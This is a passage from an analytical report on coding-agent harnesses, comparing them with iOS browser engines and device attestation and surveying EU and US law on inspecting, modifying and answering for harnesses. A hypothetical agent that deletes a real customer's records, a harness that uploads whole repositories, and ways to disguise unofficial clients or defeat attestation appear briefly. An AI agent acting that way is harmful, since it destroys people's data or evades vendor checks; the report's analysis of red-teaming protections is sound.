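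Mozilla also objects to building an engine for one region. It has asked Apple for "a single set of global rules" and says the current rules double its development costs (Cubbins, 2026, *Mozilla refuses to build an EU-only Gecko*). Vivaldi, a smaller browser company, says the strict terms of Apple's entitlement keep it from using Chromium on the iPhone (Cubbins, 2026, *Three years on iOS, Vivaldi explains why it still can’t ditch WebKit*).

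Apple has removed some obstacles to using other browser engines. It first limited testing of these engines to the EU. MacRumors' *Testing of iOS Browsers With Third-Party Engines Geofenced to EU* (2024) warned that this could slow security fixes from developers elsewhere. Apple later let browser makers test their own engines outside the EU and include both WebKit and another engine in the same app.

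In July 2025, Open Web Advocacy listed four critical barriers that remained:

- Browser makers had to start again without their existing EU users.
- Web developers outside the EU had no way to test their sites on the new engines.
- Apple had not confirmed that a browser would keep getting security updates if its user left the EU for more than 30 days.
- Apple's contract terms were one-sided.

Apple's lawyer Kyle Andeer gave a different account at an EU workshop that summer. He said that Apple had created a programme for companies such as Google and Mozilla to bring their engines to iOS, and "for whatever reason, they have chosen not to do so."

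On 23 November 2026, Open Web Advocacy published an open letter with Mozilla, Vivaldi, Shopify and many other organisations, asking the European Commission to start formal enforcement proceedings. Open Web Advocacy's *Europe Rallies for a Free and Competitive Web on iOS* (2026) estimates that the signatories represent 45,000 to 55,000 businesses and organisations. Trade associations account for much of that number, so it isn't a count of businesses that signed.

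The Commission replied in comments to Politico. It called browser competition "one of the priorities of the Digital Markets Act" and said it was in talks to make sure rivals could compete with Safari, according to Open Web Advocacy's *Commission Responds, Declares Browser Competition a Digital Markets Act Priority* (2026). It didn't say whether it would open proceedings. Apple had not publicly answered the letter by 1 December.

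### Whether the right is worth much

The right to use another engine has not yet given iPhone users a different engine, let alone a safer browser. Apple's requirements for secure code don't seem to be the main reason. None of the four barriers Open Web Advocacy lists is a demand for memory safety or faster fixes, and Mozilla's complaints are about the second app and the regional limits. There may be other barriers, because Apple's conditions prevent Mozilla from disclosing non-public details.

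A single worldwide Firefox that used Gecko in the EU and WebKit elsewhere seems technically possible, because Apple already lets one app contain two engines and turns the new capability on only for EU users. Apple's condition that the app be available only in the EU rules this out. Apple can argue that a separate app follows naturally from a law that applies only in the EU, but the condition can also make people less safe if they stop receiving updates on a long trip.

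Apple's conditions may not be the only obstacle. An engine offered in only one region might lose money whatever terms Apple set. Mozilla wants rules that apply worldwide, which the Commission has no power to impose, so even a successful EU case might not bring Gecko to the iPhone.

The DMA nevertheless sets the right test, because it requires Apple's measures to be effective. A regulator that checked only for a published procedure would conclude that Apple had complied. After more than two and a half years without a release, the Commission has good reason to examine each condition and ask Apple what risk it reduces.

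### How far the comparison with a harness goes

Browser engines and agent harnesses both handle material from strangers, and both can be given a new interface while the software underneath stays the same. Like Apple's WebKit rule, Google's terms for Antigravity allow another program to provide the interface, as T3 Code does, but require it to leave the agent loop to Google's software. Users of such a program get the strengths and flaws of Google's permission checks, just as iPhone users get those of WebKit.

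Getting users to switch is also hard in both cases. Mozilla would have to win its users again, and the developer of an independent harness has to persuade Claude subscribers to give up a large discount. But harness users already have more freedom than iPhone users, because with an API key they can run Claude in Pi without Anthropic having to approve Pi.

Several of Apple's security conditions would work well for harnesses. A public list of the flaws fixed in each version would have helped Claude Code's customers learn when Anthropic fixed the limit on deny rules. A requirement to contain attacks would be harder to meet, because the sandboxes in OpenClaw and Claude Code are optional.

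Apple's compatibility tests have no good equivalent for agent harnesses. Browser makers can share a set of tests because they broadly agree on how a web page should work. But which harness is safest depends on the model, so a harness might pass a safety test with one model and be dangerous with the next.

A browser engine confines web pages, which have no authority over the phone, while a harness confines an agent that acts with the user's authority. A page should never read the user's private files on its own, whatever the user is trying to do, so developers can build that limit in advance. An agent may need to read a private file and upload it because the user asked for that, but uploading the same file to another address could be theft. The harness can distinguish the two uploads only with information about what the user wanted and where the instruction came from. Securing a harness therefore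 takes good judgement about permissions as well as sound code, and Apple's conditions mostly cover the code.

The comparison also gives model vendors too much authority. Apple makes the iPhone's operating system and decides which apps can use just-in-time compilation, so approving an engine grants it a dangerous power. Anthropic sends a harness only text. The user, or an employer that owns the machine, grants the power to delete files or send email, and so has a better claim to decide which harness gets it. Anthropic has a legitimate interest in preventing criminal uses of its model and abuse of its service, but it can enforce those limits on its own servers, as some messaging services do when they reject unofficial clients.

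Finally, iOS sandboxes a browser with a new engine like any other app, so a flaw in the engine doesn't automatically expose the whole phone. A developer who installs Pi on a laptop has no such protection unless they add it. An outer sandbox that hides private files and blocks unapproved connections would make replacing the harness more like replacing a browser engine, because it would limit the damage from a mistake in the new software, and neither the harness nor the agent could remove those limits.

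## Phones and messaging: when a service refuses an unofficial client

An AI vendor can set its servers to reject requests from any program it hasn't approved, even though it doesn't control its customers' computers as Apple controls the iPhone. Apple's messaging service and many banking apps already block unofficial software this way. Their users' experience suggests what would happen if an AI vendor accepted requests only from approved harnesses.

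### Beeper Mini and iMessage

In December 2023, the company Beeper released Beeper Mini, an Android app that worked with iMessage, Apple's encrypted messaging service for its own devices. Fortune (2023) reported that Apple had resisted calls to bring iMessage to Android for nearly a decade. According to SlashGear's *iMessage Comes To Android*, a high-school student known as JJTech had worked out how iMessage worked and offered the work to Beeper. Beeper Mini followed Apple's protocol closely enough to exchange messages with Apple's servers without a Mac to relay them.

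Beeper argued that its app made people safer. A message between an iPhone and an Android phone normally travelled as an ordinary text, which phone companies can read. Beeper said its app encrypted every message on the user's phone, using Apple's own method, and sent it directly to Apple rather than through a Beeper server. The company published a working demonstration of the code and invited security researchers to check its claims.

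Apple blocked the app within days, saying the technique relied on fake credentials and could expose users' information and let in spam and phishing. Beeper released workarounds, and Apple blocked those too. In late December, Beeper published one last version and said it would stop if Apple blocked that as well (*Beeper releases final attempt at bringing iMessage to Android*). Beeper soon abandoned the effort.

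Apple and Beeper were mostly talking about different risks. Beeper's encryption protected the content of messages, and the published code helped outsiders check that. Apple's complaint about spam was about who could join. If every account needs a real Apple device, a spammer has to keep buying devices as Apple blocks them. A way to join without a device removes that expense, even if the first company to use it is honest. But Apple offered Android users no approved way to join, so the block sent them back to unencrypted texts. Apple had promised only to support RCS, a newer standard for texts between iPhones and Android phones, during the following year.

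Apple had to keep adjusting its defences because its servers couldn't reliably distinguish an imitation from the real client. Anthropic had the same problem when it blocked tools posing as Claude Code. Client attestation gives a server better evidence that a client is genuine.

### How a phone proves what it is running

Suppose a customer opens a banking app on an Android phone, and the bank's server requests a report on the phone's state. A part of the phone's hardware that the customer can't alter keeps a record of which operating system the phone loaded, who signed it, and whether the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) is locked. The report includes this record, identifies the app, and contains a random number from the bank so that nobody can reuse an old report.

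The hardware signs the report with a secret key that Google provided for the device. The bank can check the signature itself or use Google's Play Integrity service, which evaluates the phone and returns a short verdict. The bank then decides whether to let the customer in, ask for more proof of identity or refuse. Google stresses in Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* that Play Integrity doesn't block anyone and that each app's developer chooses how to respond.

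Engineers call the signing hardware "trusted", and the one who can trust it is the service. As Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* explains, this is because the manufacturer controls the hardware and the user doesn't. A valid report proves that the phone is running software on somebody's approved list. How much that shows about the software's safety depends on how they chose the list.

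### Why GrapheneOS fails Google's checks

GrapheneOS is an independent version of Android that its developers have made harder to attack. For example, users can deny any app network access, and the system makes common memory errors harder to exploit. GrapheneOS doesn't license Google's package of apps and services, and Google hasn't certified it, so it fails the checks that many apps require.

The table compares an updated GrapheneOS phone with a certified phone that has had no security updates for two years. Both run Android 13 or later.

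| Google's verdict | What it requires | Certified phone, two years out of date | GrapheneOS phone, up to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A physical Android device that can sign a report | Passes | Can pass |
| Device | A locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's system | Passes | Fails |
| Strong | The same, plus security updates within the last year | Fails | Fails |

Only the strong verdict depends on recent updates. When Google added that condition in May 2025, it estimated that the number of strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5%. Most phones that lost the strong verdict could presumably still get the device verdict, which apps receive by default.

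Google's checks have some security value. A certified phone has passed hundreds of compatibility tests, and a locked bootloader makes it harder for malware to hide beneath the bank's app. But an app that requires the device verdict will accept a phone with two years of known flaws and reject one on which they have been fixed.

In June 2026, some GrapheneOS users could no longer control their cars through Volkswagen's app. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) quotes an email in which Volkswagen's support staff said the app relied on "certified Android standards" and didn't support GrapheneOS. Antipov's *GrapheneOS призывает к бунту* (2026) reports that GrapheneOS asked owners to respond with one-star reviews. The Android app for the EU's digital identity wallet also enforces Play Integrity, although users asked its developers to remove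 the requirement in February 2025.

Apps could accept GrapheneOS without giving up attestation. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* explains that a service can read the hardware's report directly and compare the operating system's signing key with its own list of approved keys. GrapheneOS publishes its keys for this purpose, but only for phones that still receive proper security updates. The service can also check the date of the latest security patch. It still depends on Google for the keys built into the hardware and the list of revoked keys, but it no longer needs Google to approve the operating system.

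GrapheneOS says that apps exclude it to serve Google's business interests, not for security. For a carmaker or a bank, convenience seems a more likely reason. Google maintains Play Integrity for them, but with GrapheneOS's method they would have to verify the reports themselves and add new keys as GrapheneOS supported more phones.

### Google's 2023 proposal for web browsers

In 2023, Google engineers proposed similar checks for the web. Under their plan, called Web Environment Integrity, a website could ask for a signed statement about a visitor's device and perhaps the browser running on it. The engineers wanted to help sites tell people from bots, catch cheating in online games, and protect bank customers from imitations of their bank's software.

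Critics expected sites to use it against their own visitors. *WEI?*, from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), predicted that some sites would turn away anyone without an approved browser and operating system. In a later EFF article, *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, Doctorow (2026) argued that sites could also have refused to serve people until they turned off their ad blockers. People with photosensitive epilepsy or poor contrast vision who use browser add-ons to make pages safe or readable could also have lost access.

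The engineers replied that people could still use extensions, and that even a modified browser could request a signed statement. Educated Guesswork found this hard to reconcile with the plan's purpose. To stop cheating in a game, a site must verify that the player's browser has no modifications that help them cheat, so it has to reject browsers with unknown modifications. A statement about the device alone would be less intrusive but much weaker, because an attacker could use one genuine phone to supply signed statements for many bots. Limiting how often each device can do this would help only by making the attacker buy more phones.

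The engineers had also suggested a "holdback", in which browsers would withhold the statement from a random share of requests so that sites couldn't depend on it. At a September 2023 meeting of the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, they acknowledged that this wasn't enough. According to the minutes (W3C, 2023), neither browsers nor users had an incentive to maintain the holdback.

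Google dropped the proposal on 2 November 2023. *Increasing trust for embedded media* (Android Developers Blog, 2023) announced a narrower check for video and audio that Android apps play in embedded web pages. Device checks have since returned to the web in another form. Doctorow describes an experimental Google service, reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification, that uses an Android phone's secure hardware to verify the phone and could let companies block people who use independent versions of Android. As an alternative, Mozilla (2026) supports anonymous credentials, which would let visitors prove something about themselves without revealing who they are.

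### Verified developers on Android

Play Integrity lets an app check the phone it runs on. Google is introducing a separate rule under which phones check that an app's developer has verified their identity with Google and registered the app. Since 30 September 2026, certified phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have applied this rule to apps from participating stores.

The worldwide rollout of Android developer verification starts in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and will reach every other source of apps over the following months. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installs. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification.

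Google's rule against unregistered Android apps has exceptions. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that experienced users can still install such apps through what Google calls the advanced flow, which includes a 24-hour wait. They can also install them from a computer with Google's developer tools. The rule doesn't apply to uncertified systems, and *There's one group of Android users Google's new sideloading rules won't affect* (Sharma, 2026) reports that LineageOS, an independent version of Android, won't adopt it. The campaign group Keep Android Open therefore overstates the rule when it warns that Google will block every unregistered app on every device, "with no opt-out."

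The one-day delay has a sensible purpose, because it makes it harder for a scammer on the phone to rush someone into installing malware. But verification only identifies who is responsible for an app and doesn't show that the app is safe. It also makes small developers depend on Google even when they don't use its store, and F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, has called the rule an "existential threat".

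Google's control over phones worries GrapheneOS's developers more directly. In November, they alleged that Google was asking phone makers whether they worked with GrapheneOS and threatening them. They also feared that Google might lock the bootloader on its Pixel phones, according to Simons (2026), in *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it*. These are one side's allegations, but GrapheneOS does depend on Google's phones. Pixels have been the only ones it officially supports, though it is preparing a phone with Motorola. Even if every bank accepted its signing keys, GrapheneOS would still need phones that let people install it.

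### What an attested harness would add

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have mostly enforced their rules on harnesses through contract terms, server-side filters and account suspensions. Attestation would go further, and it is becoming easier on the computers where people run agents. Apple is bringing its version, App Attest, to Macs with macOS 27. Tsai (2026), in *Attestation News*, quotes Simon Støvring, the developer of the app Canvases, who welcomes it as a way to protect the servers behind the app's "intelligence" features. An AI vendor could use it to protect a subscription service.

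The clearest benefit would be protection against stolen credentials. If a vendor tied each sign-in to a secret key in the customer's hardware, a thief who copied the sign-in token to another computer couldn't use it there. The EU's age-verification project also uses protected hardware to stop people from copying credentials. The vendor could also limit how many devices use one plan, which would make it harder to pool or resell subscriptions.

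None of this requires the vendor to control the harness. OpenCode or Pi could use a hardware-protected key just as Claude Code could. The vendor would need attestation of the software itself only to confirm that a request came from its own unmodified harness. Such attestation would be more accurate than the filters Anthropic used in January and would make it much harder for another program to pose as Claude Code.

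Refusing unofficial harnesses would do less to stop people from misusing the model. A criminal can install the official harness on an ordinary laptop, pass the check and ask for help with an attack. The vendor would still need to examine the requests on its servers.

An approved harness can also have serious flaws. Grok Build version 0.2.93 would have passed an attestation check while it was uploading whole projects to xAI. The official Claude Code would have passed despite its limit on checking deny rules, while a company's own copy with that limit corrected would have failed. Like GrapheneOS users, the company would have safer software that the service rejects because someone changed it.

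An unmodified harness can run with its approvals turned off, so the report would tell the vendor little about how well a user is protected unless it also covered permission rules, hooks and connected tools. If it did cover them, an organisation might need the vendor's approval to add its own hook. The signing hardware could also be inaccessible from inside a container or virtual machine, and a strict vendor would then reject some of the users who had isolated their agents most carefully.

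### Approval from more than one body

A vendor could avoid some of these losses by accepting several signers, much as GrapheneOS asks apps to do. It could accept its own releases, releases from a foundation that maintains an independent harness, and versions that customers' security teams have signed with registered keys. A company could then fix a flaw in Codex, sign the result and deploy it the same day. The vendor wouldn't know whether the change was safe, but it would know whom to contact about abuse and could revoke a misused key.

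Someone would still have to choose the signers. A vendor that chose them alone could exclude competitors or set terms that only large organisations could meet. When the internet company Cloudflare asked developers of web agents to apply for its list of recognised programs, a critic quoted by Tsai objected, "An application form is not a standard." Published criteria and an appeals process would help. An outside body could also assess harnesses, but it would have to retest them as models changed.

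Vendors could also treat unapproved software less strictly. Google suggests that app developers ask for extra verification from less trusted devices instead of refusing them. An AI vendor could similarly give an unknown harness a lower rate limit or ask its user to confirm their identity more often.

For decades, customers of the American telephone network could connect only equipment from the phone company, AT&T. In 1968, the US communications regulator's Carterfone decision allowed them to attach their own as long as it didn't harm the network. Answering machines and modems followed. Educated Guesswork adds that AT&T was partly right about the danger of opening its network to outsiders, some of whom found ways to make free calls. They succeeded because the network's designers had assumed that everything connected to it was trustworthy.

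Vendors that sell access through API keys can't make that assumption, because they already receive requests from harnesses they have never seen. They need server-side checks that work no matter which program sends the request. Requiring attestation only for subscriptions would protect accounts and the discount, but vendors would still need those checks.

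## What the law says about inspecting, changing and answering for a harness

A vendor can block an unofficial client at its servers without going to court. The law matters more for the copy on the user's own machine. It affects whether a researcher may reverse-engineer that copy, what legal duties a company takes on by changing it, and who pays if the agent then destroys something. US law has more detailed rules on inspection, while EU law has more on responsibility. Legislators wrote most of these rules before coding agents were common, and it isn't yet clear how courts will apply several of them to a harness.

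### Taking a harness apart

For most researchers, the most immediate risk is breaching the vendor's terms, which commonly prohibit reverse engineering. The vendor can close the account of a researcher who breaches them.

Under the EU's 2009 Software Directive, a contract can't stop someone with a lawful copy of a program from observing, studying and testing how it works while running it. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Top System* that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors, though the contract can regulate how. Neither right requires a vendor to keep a researcher's account open.

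US researchers also have to consider section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the statute that provides for takedown notices like Anthropic's. Section 1201 bans bypassing a technical lock, such as encryption on a program's code, that controls access to a copyrighted work, even for people who never make an illegal copy. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

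One exemption covers good-faith security research. Under the text the U.S. Copyright Office published in October 2024, the researcher must work on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator has agreed. The sole purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must work in a setting designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make the software or its users safer.

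A harness on the researcher's own laptop fits these conditions fairly well. cereblab's tests of Grok Build would probably have qualified if they had involved bypassing a lock. But the researcher needs the vendor's permission to bypass a lock on the vendor's servers.

The exemption is no defence under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2022, the Justice Department announced it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under that act, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. But that policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue.

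The exemption also covers only the act of bypassing the lock. Distributing a tool for bypassing it may violate another part of section 1201, and distributing a repaired copy of a closed harness involves copying the vendor's code. A researcher could therefore probably fix Claude Code's limit on deny rules on a test machine and explain the fix publicly, but could not safely give other people the fixed program.

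### The exemption that AI researchers didn't get

Some of what people want to test in an AI system falls outside security research. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, asked the Copyright Office to extend the proposed exemption to other harmful outputs.

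The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the petition. She considered the research valuable but concluded in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) that section 1201 wasn't what was stopping it. She examined three barriers the researchers had described.

She found that a login system counts as a digital lock, and that hacking it could violate section 1201. But the researchers had described signing in with valid credentials and then breaking the platform's terms, or opening a new account after a ban. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even without authorisation.

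Rate limits don't qualify as locks, because they only require users to limit their requests, not to supply anything to get access. Waiting before sending the next request is closer to obeying the limit than to bypassing it. Perlmutter also rejected the idea that filters, safety instructions and safety training control access to a work, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts passes through them.

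Perlmutter's reasoning is also relevant to the dispute over subscriptions. A subscriber who signs in to OpenCode with their own Claude token is using a valid credential, so they probably don't violate section 1201 even where Anthropic's terms prohibit signing in this way. Disguising OpenCode as Claude Code is riskier, although one of the rulings she cites found no liability for "deceptive" methods of using a password. Defeating client attestation would be riskier still, because it would probably involve extracting a secret key or forging a signed report, which looks much more like hacking a login system.

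The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on telecommunications, had supported an exemption. It agreed that section 1201 didn't apply to most of the methods but thought certain prompts might violate it. It also believed researchers who said the law was discouraging them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the refusal still helped because a researcher threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit over a jailbreak prompt can now point to the Register's analysis. But someone who breaks encryption to study a flaw unrelated to security still has no clear protection.

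Perlmutter was right that a copyright exemption can't restore a suspended account, but in her 2024 decision she considered only generative AI offered as an online service. A researcher might instead unlock an encrypted harness on a laptop to check whether its hidden instructions make the agent treat people unfairly. That isn't obviously security research, and the decision doesn't settle whether it is legal.

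In the current round, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets 7 December 2026 as the first deadline for evidence on ten classes of new or contested exemptions. Opponents' comments are due in February and replies in March. On 28 October, the office said the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The security research exemption is among those up for renewal in the office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, so it will probably continue until October 2030.

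### Promises not to punish researchers

Since the vendor's control over accounts is the main obstacle, many researchers have asked vendors for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or ban people who follow agreed rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies protect good-faith research, even when it embarrasses them, if researchers protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service.

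In July 2023, several leading AI developers pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that few had done so, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that in 2024 none of seven top developers offered comprehensive protection.

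In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, grants limited exceptions to its terms of service, and supports the researcher if someone else sues. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer but did not name any company that had adopted the promise.

The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which limits its usefulness for research on harnesses. If a researcher tests Claude inside Pi, a promise from Anthropic would cover its model and servers but not Pi, and a skill or messaging service connected to the agent might have yet another owner.

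CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy allows researchers to do only what is needed to prove that a flaw exists, and requires them to coordinate with Anthropic on when to publish. OpenAI selects outside testers from applicants and commissions their work, which for some amounts to only five to ten hours a year. Neither arrangement would clearly have helped the people OpenAI banned for reverse engineering their televisions.

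The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains a broader commitment. Model makers that sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models and not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing or publishing. The evaluators must follow rules on privacy, safety and responsible disclosure. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all signed this chapter in 2025. But the promise seems to protect only evaluators whom a company has accepted, not every customer who decides to investigate.

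### When a change makes someone responsible under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", the person or company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A company that builds an agent from Pi and Claude and sells it under its own brand is probably the provider of that agent, even though it made neither part. The provider of an ordinary coding agent has few duties. One is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

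The duties are much heavier for high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. Under Article 25, someone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they put their name on it, substantially modify it, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in its safety assessment and it either affects whether the system complies with the act or changes the system's purpose.

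The agent's purpose therefore matters more than how much of the harness someone has changed. A company could replace the entire harness for its programmers and take on hardly any new duties. If it left Claude Code unchanged but set it up to rank job applicants, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor would then normally have to give the company the information it needed to comply, unless the vendor had clearly said that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

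An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Since August 2025, the act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. Changing a harness doesn't make anyone a model provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model becomes a provider only if they retrain it with more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

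Model providers still have to think about other people's harnesses. The code of practice applies to models, not finished AI systems, but Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to consider the software that others can be expected to integrate a model into, because that software can affect how well the safeguards work. Signatories must also test a model with tools and scaffolding (the code's word for much of what a harness does) like those it will have in use, and with the methods a capable criminal might use. A vendor that sells API keys for use with any harness is unlikely to meet this standard by testing only its own. The drafters explain in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that the chapter containing these duties is for the most advanced models on the market, so the duties don't fall on the developer of a small independent harness.

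### Liability for defective software

The AI Act mostly regulates what companies must do before harm occurs. Other laws cover compensation, including the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, manufacturers must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if they weren't careless, and they can't avoid liability by disclaiming it in their terms.

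The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A company that loses its invoices because an agent malfunctions has to rely on its contract or on national law instead.

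Manufacturers used to have a good defence if a defect arose after they had sold the product. Under the new directive, a manufacturer keeps control of its software for as long as it can supply updates. It may be liable for a defect that an update introduces, and for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. xAI could stop Grok Build's uploads within days because it had this kind of control, which would also make it harder for a vendor to avoid liability for a later defect. A manufacturer isn't responsible if it supplies an update and the owner fails to install it.

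Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer. For products without a more specific safety rule, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee, and creates a new danger or increases the risk. The modifier isn't liable for a defect in a part that the change didn't affect.

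Deleting Codex's approval checks and selling the result would very likely meet that test, but making Claude Code refuse overlong commands would not, because that change reduces the risk.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the developers, is liable for the software's defects.

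The directive is hard to apply to constantly updated software. Anthropic sometimes updates Claude Code almost daily, and it isn't settled whether an ordinary update to a program first supplied before 9 December counts as a new product. Each member state also applies the directive through its own law, so early rulings may differ.

### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of connected products, including software, to keep them secure. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess risks, ship products with secure default settings, provide security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product (normally at least five years), and publish a way to report flaws. A product may process only the data it needs for its purpose. xAI would have had great difficulty justifying Grok Build's uploads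 of whole repositories under that rule.

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty would not have required Anthropic to report the limit on deny rules, because there was no sign that attackers had used it.

A downloaded harness is almost certainly a product under this act. The vendor's servers count as part of the product if the vendor designed them for that product and it can't work properly without them. Claude Code and the Anthropic servers behind it would probably count as one product. If an independent harness calls Claude with an API key, Anthropic's servers are probably not part of that product, because the harness's developer didn't design them.

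The act treats open-source developers lightly. It doesn't cover people who contribute code to a project they don't control, or software supplied without any commercial activity. A non-profit that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use can be a "steward". Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, in some cases, report exploited flaws, but they can't be fined under the act. The OpenClaw Foundation looks like a steward, though it could lose that status for any part of the project it started to sell.

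Companies that build open-source parts into their products will also have to report flaws they find in those parts to the maintainers and share any fixes they write. This would partly address Steinberger's complaint about companies that keep private copies without contributing back, but only where the company sells a product in the EU.

It is much harder to predict how regulators will judge an agent's defaults. Both Claude Code and OpenClaw leave the sandbox off until the user turns it on, which doesn't look like a secure default. A vendor could answer that auto mode's classifier provides enough protection, and there is no settled standard for agents yet that would resolve the question.

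### An agent deletes a customer's records

Suppose a small German company stores family photographs and letters for private customers. In 2027, one of its developers asks an agent to remove old test accounts. The agent mistakes a real customer's account for a test account and deletes her records, and the company has no backup.

The customer's first claim is against the company, whichever harness the developer used. The company had a contract with her, and EU data protection law made it responsible for protecting her personal data from accidental loss. It can't avoid that responsibility by blaming the agent. The harness affects who else she can claim against and whether the company can recover its costs.

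If the company used the vendor's harness unmodified, the vendor is the manufacturer, and the customer can claim against the vendor despite never having dealt with it. She has to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. The vendor would probably reply that the developer's instructions were unclear or that the developer had turned off the approval prompts. That may not be enough, because courts must also consider foreseeable misuse. The company's own claim against the vendor is weaker, since contracts between businesses can limit liability. CyberScoop notes, for example, that Anthropic's terms disclaim warranties of accuracy and security.

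Suppose the company had added a hook to block deletions of real accounts, but the hook never ran because someone mistyped its path. A hook meant to add a check is unlikely to be a substantial modification, so the vendor remains the manufacturer. Claude Code's default is to let an action proceed when a hook fails in this way, and the customer could argue that allowing the deletion was a defect. The vendor could answer that its documentation describes this behaviour and that the company could have changed the setting.

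The result would be different if the company's own code had caused the deletion. The vendor is responsible for added components if it authorised or consented to them, but under the directive's preamble, merely making a connection technically possible isn't consent. It is an open question whether a vendor consents by documenting hooks and encouraging customers to write them.

In the last version, the company used an independent harness with an API key. The harness's developer is the manufacturer if the harness is a commercial product. If volunteers published it for free, they are exempt, but the customer could claim against the model's vendor if the model was defective, on the theory that it was a component of the agent. The vendor would argue that the model only proposed the deletion and that any competent harness would have stopped it, which would be hard to disprove.

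The company might also be a manufacturer in this version, because the directive's definition includes businesses that develop a product for their own use. A company that wrote its agent from scratch would surely qualify. Installing Pi and pasting in an API key probably wouldn't make it a manufacturer, though no court has said how much assembly would.

| What the company used | Who probably answers to the customer | What is unsettled |
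|---|---|---|
| Vendor's harness | The company, and the vendor if the agent was defective | How safe the public may expect an agent to be |
| Vendor's harness with company hooks | The company, and the vendor if its own software was defective | Whether supporting hooks amounts to consenting to them |
| Independent harness with an API key | The company, and the harness's developer if it is commercial | Whether the model is a defective component, and whether the company is a manufacturer |

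If more than one business is liable under the directive, the customer can claim the full amount from any of them. The company is worst off with a free independent harness, because it may have nobody to recover its costs from. That gives a cautious business a reason to stay with a vendor or to buy the independent harness from a company that takes responsibility for it. If the agent had deleted a business customer's accounts instead of family photographs, the directive would not apply in any of the three versions, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on the contracts.

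### Competition law

No competition authority appears to have opened a public case about restrictions on agent harnesses. The closest is probably the European Commission's investigation, opened in December 2025, into Meta's terms for AI companies that offer chatbots through WhatsApp, but that concerns access to a messaging service. The Digital Markets Act's rule on browser engines doesn't cover harnesses, so an EU authority would have to use the general ban on abusing a dominant position.

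An authority would first have to show that the vendor is dominant, which would be difficult while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are competing for the same developers and OpenAI lets subscribers use their plans in Pi and OpenCode. It might define a narrower market, for instance if it found that customers who had built their work around Claude couldn't realistically leave.

It would then have to show abuse. One possible abuse is tying, in which a company uses its power over one product to push customers into taking another. Anthropic would answer that anyone with an API key can buy access to Claude without Claude Code.

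The price gap might be a better basis. EU law recognises a margin squeeze, in which a dominant company charges rivals so much for something they need that even equally efficient rivals can't match its retail price. Suppose the average subscriber to the $200 Claude plan uses 15% of the maximum, as one Hacker News commenter guessed. If the full plan is worth $1,000, the lowest estimate, a rival would pay $150 per customer at API prices and could still match the plan's price. At Zed's higher estimates, the same customer would cost the rival between $450 and $900. An authority would need the vendor's usage figures to tell which is closer.

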